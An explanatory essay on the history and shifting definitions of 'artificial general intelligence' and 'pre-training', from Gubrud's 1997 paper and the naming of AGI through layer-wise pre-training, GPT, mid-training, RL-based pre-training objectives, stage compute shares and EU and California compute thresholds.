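# How AGI and pre-training are defined, and how the definitions have changed

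## The two terms and where AGI came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability comparable to a human's. Researchers disagree about which abilities count and which humans to compare with, and no definition is generally accepted. Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training an AI model. For the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it usually consists of predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of data.

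Pre-training is a method that people came to link with the goal of AGI because models trained only to predict text could also translate, summarise and answer questions, which many saw as the beginnings of generality. The term AGI is older than those models, and the people who first used it were thinking of other machines.

### Narrow AI

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, but it could not play draughts or read a newspaper. It searched about 200 million chess positions a second and scored them with a formula its builders had tuned for chess. The formula included terms for king safety and the arrangement of pawns, which have no meaning outside chess, so none of Deep Blue's skill could transfer to other tasks.

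Narrow AI performs well at one task or a small set of tasks and cannot carry that skill over to others. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, class Deep Blue as superhuman but narrow. How well a system performs is separate from how general it is. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, illustrates this with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models, by contrast, were barely articulate but could attempt almost any subject.

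AGI also differs from superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at most or all mental tasks. People often confuse the two in everyday use.

### Gubrud's paper on arms races

The earliest definition of AGI that historians of the term quote comes from *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which Mark Gubrud wrote as a graduate student at the University of Maryland. The paper is mainly about the military dangers of molecular manufacturing, in which hypothetical machines would assemble products, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. Two rival countries with such machines could each build a vast arsenal in days, and whichever started late might lose everything. Gubrud argued that advanced AI could lead to the same danger by replacing human workers and soldiers, who limit a war effort because they get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse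 to fight.

Gubrud defined AGI as systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, that can gain general knowledge and reason with it, and that people could use in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) treat Gubrud's definition as one that stresses process, because it compares the machine with the brain. That reading fits the definition's opening words, but Gubrud then loosened the comparison. The systems might or might not be modelled on the brain, and they need not be conscious or have any competence that their job does not require. The test was whether they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. Gubrud also expected real systems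 to be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and to bypass human equivalence rather than stop at it.

Some later accounts of Gubrud's definition omit the words "industrial or military". Kahn's history of the term in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), both quote it without them. The omission matters a little, because the shortened version reads as a general statement about human-like thought. The full definition sets a practical test of whether a machine could take over the work of a factory or an army. That makes it closer to later definitions based on paid work than to those based on psychology.

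Merriam-Webster dates the first known use of *artificial general intelligence* to 1989, while Dictionary.com dates the term to 2005–10. Gubrud's 1997 paper shows that the later date is wrong. The earlier date may be right, but Kahn, Burnell and colleagues, and Morris and colleagues all begin with Gubrud and cite no text from 1989. Any use that year seems to have had no effect on the debate over the term's meaning. Gubrud's paper had almost no influence either, and the term spread only after someone else had thought of it.

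### A title for a book

In the early 2000s the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on machines with broad abilities, with the working title "Real AI". In MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel recalled that he found this title too edgy, because narrow AI is also real AI, and emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought the phrase lacked pizazz but found nothing better.

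The accounts differ slightly on dates. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, place the suggestion in 2001 and say Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers "2002 or so" and says the book appeared in 2005. Springer, the book's publisher, lists the hardcover for 30 November 2006, with a copyright date of 2007, so Goertzel seems to have misremembered the publication year.

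The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) defines AGI, "loosely speaking", as a system with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". It would also be able to solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and learn to solve problems that it "didn't know about" when it was built.

Gubrud's definition has no exact equivalent of that last requirement. The systems he describes acquire knowledge, but the test is whether they can do the job. For Goertzel and Pennachin, a system that started with many skills but could not learn more would fall short, however useful it was. Their introductory chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, applies this point to the General Problem Solver, an early program that split a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules could deal with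 each one. The program solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Pennachin and Goertzel denied that these were really general problems, because the program did no learning.

The definition is vague, as its authors more or less admitted. Kahn asks what a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding would be, and which complex problems count. The vagueness mattered less at the time, because people used the term mainly to distinguish a small research community from a field that worked almost entirely on specialised programs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has likewise argued that the term exists chiefly as a reaction to narrow AI. In a later volume on the field's foundations, Wang and Goertzel described intelligence as a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas, and treated the exact definition of AGI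 as one of the questions the field had yet to answer.

### Why not "strong AI" or "human-level AI"?

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for roughly the same idea, but Goertzel gives two reasons for avoiding that term. First, its natural opposite is "weak AI", which seemed a needlessly rude description of a program like Deep Blue. Second, "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy. John Searle had used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind, as opposed to behaving as if it had one. A person can reject that thesis and still expect AGI. Gubrud had also separated AGI from the question of consciousness.

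While the book was in preparation, "human-level" intelligence had begun to appear in the titles of academic workshops. The editors welcomed the interest but disliked the label. They pointed out that people are much better at some tasks than at others, and that many of the systems in the book did not imitate the brain at all. It was unclear what "human-level" would mean for a machine with different strengths from a person's. The editors' own definition therefore contains no comparison with people.

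Most later definitions brought back the comparison with humans. For example, Legg, whom Kahn quotes, now sets the minimum bar for AGI at the kinds of mental tasks an ordinary person can do. The comparison also brought back the editors' difficulty, because current models have a jagged profile, meaning that one system has both very strong and very weak abilities.

Goertzel had doubts about the chosen name too. He thought "general" was too strong, since every real system will handle some kinds of problem better than others. In their chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel make the same point about people, who are quick at reading faces and slow at abstract probability. On this view, generality comes in degrees, and the term does not specify how much is enough.

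### How developers make a language model

The present debate centres on large language models. Training methods vary between companies, and developers do not all divide training into stages in the same way, but the usual sequence is as follows.

1. **Random weights.** Engineers set up a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, and so does the output. The network handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

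2. **Pre-training.** The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program checks the probability given to the token that actually came next and nudges all the weights so as to raise it. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the network gives "Paris" a 2% chance after "The capital of France is", the error is about 3.9; at 90% it is about 0.1. After trillions of tokens the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may simply produce more questions.

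3. **Mid-training.** Training continues on a smaller and more selected body of data, such as mathematics, code and long documents. The task is usually still to predict the next token.

4. **Fine-tuning.** Post-training, the work of turning the model into an assistant or agent, often begins here. The model trains on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good responses, and picks up the habit of answering.

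5. **Reinforcement learning (RL).** The model attempts tasks, and people, other models or automatic checks score the attempts. A check might consist of running a program to see whether it works. The training program then adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. RL is also part of post-training.

6. **Use.** The developer releases the model inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. The weights normally stay fixed from then on. A model can use what a person tells it during a conversation, but the information is gone afterwards unless the harness saves it. Continual learning, which means acquiring and keeping new knowledge and skills during use, would need something more.

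The link with AGI comes from the second step. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's article that next-token prediction is a special task, because predicting text well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. That could make the resulting system less narrow than one trained on chess, which is also a single task. The sixth step fits poorly with the 2007 definition, which requires a system that goes on learning.

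### What a definition has to settle

Definitions of AGI differ in the tasks they require. Gubrud's covered industrial and military work. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed a much narrower test to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, asking whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied that AGI had already arrived, but added that the company need not keep its value. Kahn observes that few researchers would accept that test, since a founder can succeed without many of the abilities that people have. A definition also has to specify whether physical work counts. If it does, a system with no body to control doesn't qualify, however well it reasons.

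A definition that compares AGI with humans could use an average person, a professional in the relevant field or the best expert in every field. No one meets the last standard. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, roughly equivalent to an American high-school degree. Even with a fixed sample, the standard can vary widely with the percentile required. A system that scores above the median on every ability they list matches at least half the sample on each, while one at the 99th percentile throughout matches almost everyone.

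Whether a person or a machine is more general depends on whether the definition counts existing skills or the ability to gain new ones. A new graduate may know no tax law but be able to master it in a few years, while a language model may answer tax questions on its first day and be no better at the job a year later. Gubrud noted that a machine can be copied without a 20-year education, so a copy could be widely competent even if it never learned anything further. In Musser's article, Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the amount of material that today's models need. He says a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better.

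A test can measure a language model alone or together with its tools, and the results can differ. A model that makes mistakes when multiplying long numbers will get them right with a calculator program. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and because people use the parts together. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software and tools around it, which is odd, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Their protocol gives the human sample the same access to external tools as the AI, which makes the comparison fairer but does not show how much of the result is due to the model itself.

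## What counts as pre-training

Researchers had used the word "pre-training" for almost thirty years before ChatGPT appeared. They usually meant a way of finding good starting weights before the main training began, which was a smaller step than the long run that now produces a base model. The "pre" comes from this older meaning, which still affects arguments about where pre-training ends.

### The word before 2006

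The word "pre-training" was in use by 1993, 25 years before two famous papers on language models put it in their titles. That year, Li, Alnuweiri and colleagues proposed a method called Delta Pre-Training in *Acceleration of back propagation through initial weight pre-training with delta rule*. Backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, works backwards from the error in the output to find how each weight should change. Engineers usually started it from random weights. Li and colleagues first set the weights with the delta rule, a simpler correction rule from the days of single-layer networks, and then ran backpropagation as normal. In their simulations, the network finished learning considerably sooner.

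A year later, in *Neural Transplant Surgery*, Vamplew and Adams (1994) used the word for a different shortcut. A recurrent network feeds some of its earlier activity back into itself and is harder to train than an ordinary network. They "transplanted" weights into a recurrent network from one without those loops, so training it took much less computation.

Others had similar ideas under other names. In *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*, Pratt (1992) reused weights from a related task and called this transfer. In *Learning Complex, Extended Sequences Using the Principle of History Compression*, Schmidhuber (1992) described a stack of recurrent networks that learned to predict a sequence, on the principle that "only unexpected inputs can be relevant". His later retrospective, *Deep Learning* (2020), describes the 1991 version of this system as unsupervised pre-training,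 where "unsupervised" means that it needed no human labels. The method therefore arguably dates from 1991, and the term "pre-training" was in print by 1993.

### Training one layer at a time

Pre-training became prominent in 2006 because it seemed to solve a problem that had held back deep networks, which have many layers. Training tended to settle on a poor solution if the random starting weights were large, and if they were small, the correction signal almost vanished by the time it reached the early layers. *Reducing the dimensionality of data with neural networks* (Hinton and Salakhutdinov, 2006) used pre-training to find good starting weights.

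1. They trained a single layer of feature detectors on unlabelled images. For each image some detectors switched on, and the layer used them to produce its own version of the image. The program strengthened the link between a pixel and a detector that were on together for the real image, and weakened it if they were on together for the layer's own version.

2. They then treated the activity of those detectors as if it were a new set of data, and trained a second layer on it in the same way. They repeated this for as many layers as they wanted.

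3. They unfolded the stack into two halves, one that compressed an image into a short code and one that rebuilt the image from the code.

4. They adjusted all the weights together by backpropagation, and called this last step fine-tuning.

One of these networks compressed 784-pixel images of handwritten digits into 30 numbers and reconstructed them well. In a test on drawings of curves, a very deep network without pre-training always produced the average of the training images, no matter how long it was fine-tuned. Pre-training also helped with classification: on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a pre-trained network misclassified 1.2% of the test images, compared with 1.6% for the best reported network trained from random weights.

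Hinton and Salakhutdinov attributed the gain to images containing far more information than their labels. Most of the information in the weights therefore comes from modelling the images, and the labels only adjust the weights slightly. People often explain the success of language models in much the same way, with text in place of images.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) tested several explanations in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* They trained networks of different depths on MNIST from up to 400 random starting points each. With pre-training, the error on test images fell steadily from one hidden layer to four, but performance got worse at five. Without pre-training, the error rose after two layers, and they could not train five-layer networks effectively.

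Erhan and colleagues tested whether pre-training helped by giving the weights a better range of sizes, and found that this accounted for little of the benefit. They recorded the distribution of pre-trained weights in each layer and drew new weights from it at random. The new weights had the right sizes but no longer worked together. For two-layer networks, the test error was 1.77% with ordinary random weights, 1.69% with the redrawn weights and 1.37% with real pre-training.

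Erhan and colleagues concluded that pre-training works mainly as a regulariser, meaning that it steers a network away from solutions that fit the training data but fail on other data. When a pre-trained network and one without pre-training fitted the training images equally well, the pre-trained one did better on new images. If pre-training had helped mainly by making the training data easier to fit, the pre-trained networks should have had lower training error, but the deeper ones often did not. The conclusion also fits their finding that pre-training harmed very small networks, which have few detectors. Pre-training may use these up on image features unrelated to which digit is shown.

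An ordinary regulariser helps less as the amount of training data grows, but in Erhan and colleagues' experiment the advantage of pre-training persisted over 10 million training examples. They argued that the earliest examples push a network into a region of possible solutions that it can't easily leave, so the benefit of a good starting point lasts. The same experiment complicates their main conclusion that pre-training acts as a regulariser, because with this much data the pre-trained network also fitted its training examples better than a network without pre-training.

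In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained an eight-layer image classifier from random weights, without first pre-training it layer by layer. They used 1.2 million labelled photographs, faster chips and a different kind of artificial neuron. Layer-by-layer pre-training soon became largely unnecessary, but researchers kept using the term "pre-training".

### Labelled photographs as preparation

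Researchers in computer vision kept the two steps but made the first one supervised. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), Girshick and colleagues wanted to find and name the objects in a photograph, but they had too few labelled examples to train a large network. They noted that the usual solution was unsupervised pre-training. Instead, they used supervised pre-training on a large set of labelled photographs, the part of ImageNet used for an annual competition.

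Agrawal and colleagues explain the procedure in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014). An engineer trains the network to sort ImageNet photographs into categories, then replaces the final layer, which is useful only for those categories, with a randomly initialized one that has an output for each category in the new task. The engineer then continues training on the small dataset, making changes to the weights a tenth as large as before to avoid destroying what the network has learned.

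In Girshick and colleagues' system, fine-tuning raised the standard accuracy score for detection by 8 percentage points. The system scored 54% on a 2010 benchmark, compared with 33% for a highly tuned older method. The pre-training task, classifying photographs, was now useful in its own right, but its purpose was still to prepare the system for a different task. *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2020) describes this pattern more generally, with pre-training on a "standard, generic task" as the first step and fine-tuning on the target task as the second.

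### The language models of 2018

Text has an advantage over photographs because nobody has to label it. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder used this advantage in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018), which introduced ULMFiT. They trained a model to predict the next word of general text, continued the same training on text from the target area, such as film reviews, and then used labelled examples to train a classifier for tasks such as deciding whether a review was favourable.

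Howard and Ruder called the middle step fine-tuning, but many developers would now call it continued pre-training because it used the same objective as the first step on narrower data.

A few months later, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described the first GPT in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018). GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and the transformer is the network design behind almost all later language models. The researchers trained the model to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. For each task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, they then added a small output layer and fine-tuned the whole model on labelled examples.

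Google's BERT, which Devlin and colleagues introduced that October, was trained differently. The training program selected about 15% of the tokens in a passage, hid most of them, and had the model predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. The model also had to predict whether two passages were adjacent in the source. BERT was very good at classifying text and answering questions about it, but it was not designed to generate text. A definition that limits pre-training to next-token prediction would exclude BERT, even though the paper's title includes the word "pre-training".

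In all three cases the language model was an intermediate product. The training people cared about came afterwards, once for each task, so "pre-training" was a natural name for whatever came before it.

### The next-token objective

Radford and colleagues wrote GPT's objective as a sum of logarithms to make as large as possible. Developers now more often write it as an average loss to make as small as possible, which comes to the same thing:

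L(Θ) = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here u₁ to u_N are the tokens of the training text, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use for each prediction, and Θ is the set of all the model's weights. P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Σ is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole text.

Suppose a text begins "The dog barked loudly" and the model, given "The", assigns "dog" a probability of 0.05. It then assigns "barked" 0.5 and "loudly" 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 3.00, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, 2.00, is the loss. After more training, the probabilities might rise to 0.08, 0.7 and 0.3, which gives a loss of 1.36. Raising e to the power of the loss gives perplexity, a more intuitive measure. Here it falls from about 7.4 to 3.9, roughly like going from a choice among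 seven equally likely tokens to a choice among four.

The formula does not refer to usefulness, truth, any particular task or the source of the text. A developer can therefore apply it to web pages, solved mathematics problems or conversations written by another model. Training stages with quite different purposes can share this one objective, which causes much of the present confusion about what counts as pre-training.

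### When the preparation became the main event

In 2020 Brown and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the second step, fine-tuning. Their paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights trained on about 300 billion tokens. To get a translation, a user wrote an instruction in the prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and the model continued the pattern without any change to its weights. GPT-3 did worse than fine-tuned models on many tests but matched or beat them on some, even though it had not been trained specifically for any of the tests.

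OpenAI kept the name "pre-training" even though no other stage had to follow it, so for a while the name was a misnomer. In 2022, OpenAI began to fine-tune its models to follow instructions and to train them by reinforcement learning on human ratings, which led to ChatGPT. "Post-training" became the usual name for these later stages, so models now go through pre-training and post-training, but no stage is called simply "training". Sutskever has argued that the word "pre-training" also shaped what people expected of AGI.

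### Rival criteria

Researchers now rely on at least five criteria for pre-training, and seldom specify which.

The oldest definition is based on order, and counts whatever training comes first as pre-training. A second is based on the training objective. *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-training as learning general language understanding from massive bodies of text by minimising the next-token loss. This description also includes breadth as a criterion, since the text has to be massive and the understanding general. Other people define pre-training by its purpose, and count a stage if it prepares a model for further training. A final criterion is the amount of computation. Yano and colleagues remark that pre-training typically takes much more computation than the other stages, and in everyday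 use "the pre-training run" often just means the run that uses the most.

Most of these criteria give the same answer for GPT-3, which is probably why few people felt a need to choose between them, but they give different answers for earlier cases. The 1993 method meets the criteria of order and purpose, but it was a preliminary step that took little computation. Hinton and Salakhutdinov pre-trained on data no broader than the images, or in one case the news stories, that the finished network would handle. ImageNet pre-training was broad and took a lot of computation, but it involved no text.

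Judging pre-training by its purpose, which is to prepare a model for later training, can change which model a developer picks, as Yano and colleagues' experiments show. Developers usually make smaller weight changes towards the end of pre-training, which lowers the next-token loss. Yano and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, some in the usual way and some with changes of constant size to the end. The 8-billion-weight model with constant changes scored 0.8 points below the best conventional one on tests straight after pre-training, but was 1.1 points ahead after fine-tuning. A developer who chose by pre-training loss would have picked the model that did worse after fine-tuning. The differences are small and come from two model sizes, though both sizes showed the same reversal.

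### Mid-training

Mid-training usually keeps the next-token objective, so it counts as pre-training if pre-training is defined by its objective, but it may not under other definitions. Yano and colleagues write that pre-training sometimes consists of standard pre-training and mid-training, but a page later they treat mid-training as an intermediate stage between pre-training and post-training.

Developers also use the term "mid-training" inconsistently. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Microsoft's Phi-3.5 team used it for a phase that added more languages and longer documents. For Yi-Lightning, a Chinese model, it meant a transitional period in which the mix of data shifted in a controlled way. For the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, mid-training combined a planned mix of data with annealing, a gradual reduction in the size of the weight changes. *Mid-Training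 of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds its account around annealing but also includes the training that lets a model handle longer documents.

Mo and colleagues collected token counts from developers' reports. The shares in the last column follow from those counts.

| Model | Tokens in the general stage or stages | Tokens in later next-token stages | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
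| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 120 billion | 0.8% |
| Phi-4 | about 10 trillion | 250 billion | 2.4% |
| SmolLM2 | 10 trillion | about 1.1 trillion | 10% |
| Nemotron-4 | 8 trillion | 1 trillion | 11% |
| Qwen3 | 30 trillion | 5 trillion, plus hundreds of billions | over 14% |
| Apple Foundation Model | 6.3 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 15% |

The table makes the stages look more comparable than they are. DeepSeek used its 120 billion tokens only to train the model to handle longer documents, whereas Qwen3's 5 trillion tokens included extra science, code and reasoning data. Mo and colleagues also describe all three of Qwen3's stages as pre-training, even though their survey is about mid-training.

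*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) treats training as a sequence of phases, each with its own data and objective, and defines mid-training as any phase between pre-training and post-training. The mid-training dataset is typically more specialised than the pre-training dataset but still includes some of the same data. It is smaller than the pre-training dataset and larger than the post-training dataset. Continued pre-training is the limiting case of mid-training, in which the dataset contains no general data.

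Liu and colleagues tested whether the distinction matters in practice. They trained models with between 70 million and 1 billion weights on 128 billion tokens. For some models they replaced part of the web text, from a certain point on, with code, mathematics, instructions, questions and answers, or better web pages. They then fine-tuned every model on four smaller datasets and measured the loss on the new task and, to see how much the model had forgotten, on ordinary web text.

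Mid-training reduced the loss when the mixture matched the subject of the final task, and had little effect otherwise. In the largest model, a mixture with 20% code reduced the loss on Python code from 2.17 to 1.89, and a mixture with 12% mathematics reduced the loss on school mathematics problems from 0.94 to 0.85. Liu and colleagues infer that mid-training bridges the gap between web text and the final task, so it helps most when the two look very different.

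They support this with a bound on forgetting. If J_P is the loss on the pre-training data and J_T the loss on the fine-tuning data, then the increase in J_P during fine-tuning satisfies

increase in J_P ≤ −η Σ ⟨∇J_P, ∇J_T⟩ + L_P η (J_T(θ₀) − J_T*)

The first term is large when the changes that improve the new task damage the old one. The angle brackets measure how closely the two directions of change agree, and η is the size of each step. In the second term, J_T(θ₀) is the loss on the new task when fine-tuning begins and J_T* is the lowest possible loss, so the difference between them is how far the loss can still fall. L_P is a constant that reflects how sharply the old loss can curve. Mid-training gives fine-tuning a better starting point θ₀, which shrinks this difference and lowers the second term. The experiments mostly found less forgetting, although a lower limit does not guarantee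 it.

Mid-training also beat continued pre-training on specialised data alone. For a model with 160 million weights, the loss on Python code after fine-tuning was 2.31 with no special phase, 2.22 after continued pre-training on pure code and 2.13 after mid-training on the mixture. Pure code also made the model worse at ordinary web text, while the mixture made it better. However, the mixture began after 12.6 billion tokens and the pure code only after 83 billion, so timing may explain part of the difference. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues found that a mixture with 80% code gave the best results on code if it started early, but did much worse than one with 10% code if it started late.

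Their default code experiment also fits their definition poorly. The mid-training phase started at 12.6 billion tokens out of 128 billion, so it took up about nine tenths of the run. It was mid-training by its place in the sequence, but judging by its compute and objective, most people would say that the model was still in pre-training, with an unusual amount of code in its data.

Tu and colleagues distinguish mid-training from continued pre-training partly by intention. They define mid-training as a deliberate stage in building a general model that keeps some of the earlier data and continues from the earlier settings. Continued pre-training, in their account, adapts a model to one field without regard to the earlier data or settings. An outsider can check the mix of data if the developer publishes it, but can't check the intention, and both stages may run on the same code.

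### Instructions and synthetic text in the mix

Defining pre-training by its objective is also difficult because developers often put post-training material into the earlier stages. If a developer writes out fine-tuning examples as plain text and adds them to the pre-training mix, the model learns to predict the responses token by token and picks up some of the habit of answering before post-training begins. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which a small share of instruction data, such as 1% of the training examples, greatly reduced the instruction training needed later and made RL more effective.

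Liu and colleagues got a less encouraging result. A mixture with 5% instructions made almost no difference to any of their four fine-tuning tasks. Their models were small and they did not test RL, so the two findings may both be right. (The OctoThinker experiments, on how mid-training affects later RL, bear more directly on that question.)

A "base model" with instructions in its training data is not quite the raw text predictor its name suggests. If it answers a question politely, a researcher cannot simply attribute that to predicting ordinary text. Because the training objective stayed the same throughout, the researcher could detect the difference only by applying the criterion of breadth or examining the data closely.

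Synthetic text, written by another model, raises a similar problem. Tu and colleagues report that the specialised material in OLMo 2's mid-training was mainly synthetic. Developers may have a strong model rewrite messy web pages as clean explanations, turn documents into questions and answers, or produce new mathematics problems with solutions. The new model then trains on this text by ordinary next-token prediction, but part of what it learns comes from the first model's post-training. Too much synthetic text can harm a model. In earlier experiments that Tu and colleagues cite, models trained on synthetic data alone produced more invented facts.

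### Reinforcement learning inside pre-training

In 2025 two research groups went further and changed the pre-training objective. *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, by Dong and colleagues at Microsoft, turned next-token prediction into a reinforcement learning task. The model reads a passage, reasons in writing about what comes next, and then makes a prediction. It gets a reward only if the prediction matches the real text. Because ordinary text supplies the correct answers, nobody has to write problems or grade the model's responses.

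Dong and colleagues called their method pre-training, but they started from a 14-billion-weight model that had already been pre-trained and then fine-tuned on worked reasoning. They trained it further on text from a few thousand competition mathematics problems. This was post-training, judged by its place in the training order, the breadth of its data and the compute it used. The case for calling it pre-training is that the model was still trained to predict the next token of existing text, and that the method could in principle run on any text.

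Hatamizadeh and colleagues at NVIDIA made a stronger case in *RLP: Reinforcement as a Pretraining Objective*. Their reward depends on how much the reasoning helps. The program compares the probability of the real next token after the model has reasoned with the probability that a slowly updated copy of the model gives without reasoning:

reward = log P(next token | earlier text and reasoning) − log P(next token | earlier text)

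If the reasoning raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the reward is about 1.39. If the reasoning misleads the model and lowers the probability from 10% to 5%, the reward is about −0.69. A correct guess that the model would have made anyway gets almost no reward, so the reward carries more information than a right-or-wrong score.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied this to base models, before any post-training. One was an intermediate version of NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight Nemotron Nano model, whose average score on a set of mathematics and science tests rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. Chronologically, then, RL came before the end of pre-training. The model still needed a huge amount of ordinary next-token prediction first, because a network with random weights cannot write any reasoning to reward.

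Because of these methods, pre-training can no longer be equated with prediction, or post-training with RL. RLP uses general text and comes before fine-tuning, so it counts as pre-training by breadth, order and purpose. It is also RL by any normal definition, because it has a model attempt something and rewards the attempts that work. The name of a training stage therefore no longer identifies the method, and explaining how a model learned something requires knowing both.

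### How much computation each stage uses

Developers can measure how much computing time each stage of training takes, but most do not publish the figures. The clearest figures come from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training, 119,000 to extend it to longer documents and only 5,000 for post-training. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.) In 2025 DeepSeek reported another 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5.5% of the pre-training figure, for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3's base model mainly through RL.

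The share then grew. In December 2025 DeepSeek put the post-training budget for its V3.2 model at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. xAI had gone much further that July, when it launched Grok 4 with a chart that showed RL using about as much computation as pre-training. The chart had no detailed accounts behind it, so it is weaker evidence than a table of GPU-hours. If it was roughly right, the amount of RL in well-known models from 2025 ranged from a twentieth of the pre-training amount to about the same amount. In 2026 Yano and colleagues stated that pre-training typically costs much more than the other stages, which fits the DeepSeek figures but not Grok 4.

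A stage's share of training also depends on the unit used to measure it. DeepSeek-V3's training on longer documents used 0.8% of the tokens but over 4% of the GPU-hours. RL's share of GPU-hours can be higher than its share of arithmetic operations, because RL spends much of its time generating text, which often leaves part of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

Outsiders may not know whether the newest models involved a new pre-training run. A company can improve a product by starting again from random weights, or by giving an existing base model more mid-training and RL. Stratechery asked Greg Brockman whether GPT-6 Astra was "a new pre-train" in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026. Brockman answered that OpenAI was not discussing internal details. He added that this was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs,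 but did not specify which stages the run included.

### How the law counts training compute

Lawmakers have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a rough sign of how capable and risky the model is. A legal threshold has to specify which operations count. If it covered only pre-training, a company could avoid it by moving work into a later stage or by calling pre-training something else.

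The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The Act's recitals include pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in this total. Guidelines published by the European Commission in July 2025 also count cumulative compute, and they treat a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Suppose a company spends 7 × 10²⁴ operations on broad next-token prediction, 1 × 10²⁴ on mid-training and 3 × 10²⁴ on RL. The first stage alone is below the threshold for systemic risk, but the total, 1.1 × 10²⁵, is above it.

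The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Under an indicative threshold, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Here too the name of the stage doesn't matter, and a large RL run counts the same way as a large run of continued pre-training.

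California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modifications by the developer. The statute's list does not mention synthetic data, so European rules are clearer about whether a company should count the compute its older model used to generate training text for a new one.

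Because both laws add up the stages of training, neither needs to define pre-training for its thresholds. The European guidelines still need the term, but only to establish when a model's lifecycle begins. The Commission says it begins at the start of the "large pre-training run", the foundational run that builds general capabilities from a large amount of data, and treats the provider's later work on the model as part of the same lifecycle. This definition requires the run to be broad and to come first but doesn't specify a training objective, so a large first run would qualify even if some of it used RL.

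## AGI as the full range of human mental abilities

Developers use pre-training to give a model general capabilities, but they rarely specify which ones an AGI would need. Some definitions draw these capabilities from human psychology. Under these definitions, an AGI can do whatever a human mind can do, about as well as people or better.

### Why use people as the standard?

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from the observation that people are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts. They also complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting, because when a specialised system masters a task that seemed to need intelligence, people stop treating that task as a good test. A list of human abilities is harder to revise in this way, because psychologists drew it up to describe people, long before anyone could test a chatbot on it.

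Psychologists have also been measuring these abilities for more than a century. Many of their tests try to isolate one ability, such as remembering a list or spotting a rule. If an AI system does badly on such a test, researchers learn something about what it lacks. A failed attempt at a whole job is harder to interpret, since the system might have misread the instructions, forgotten them or planned badly.

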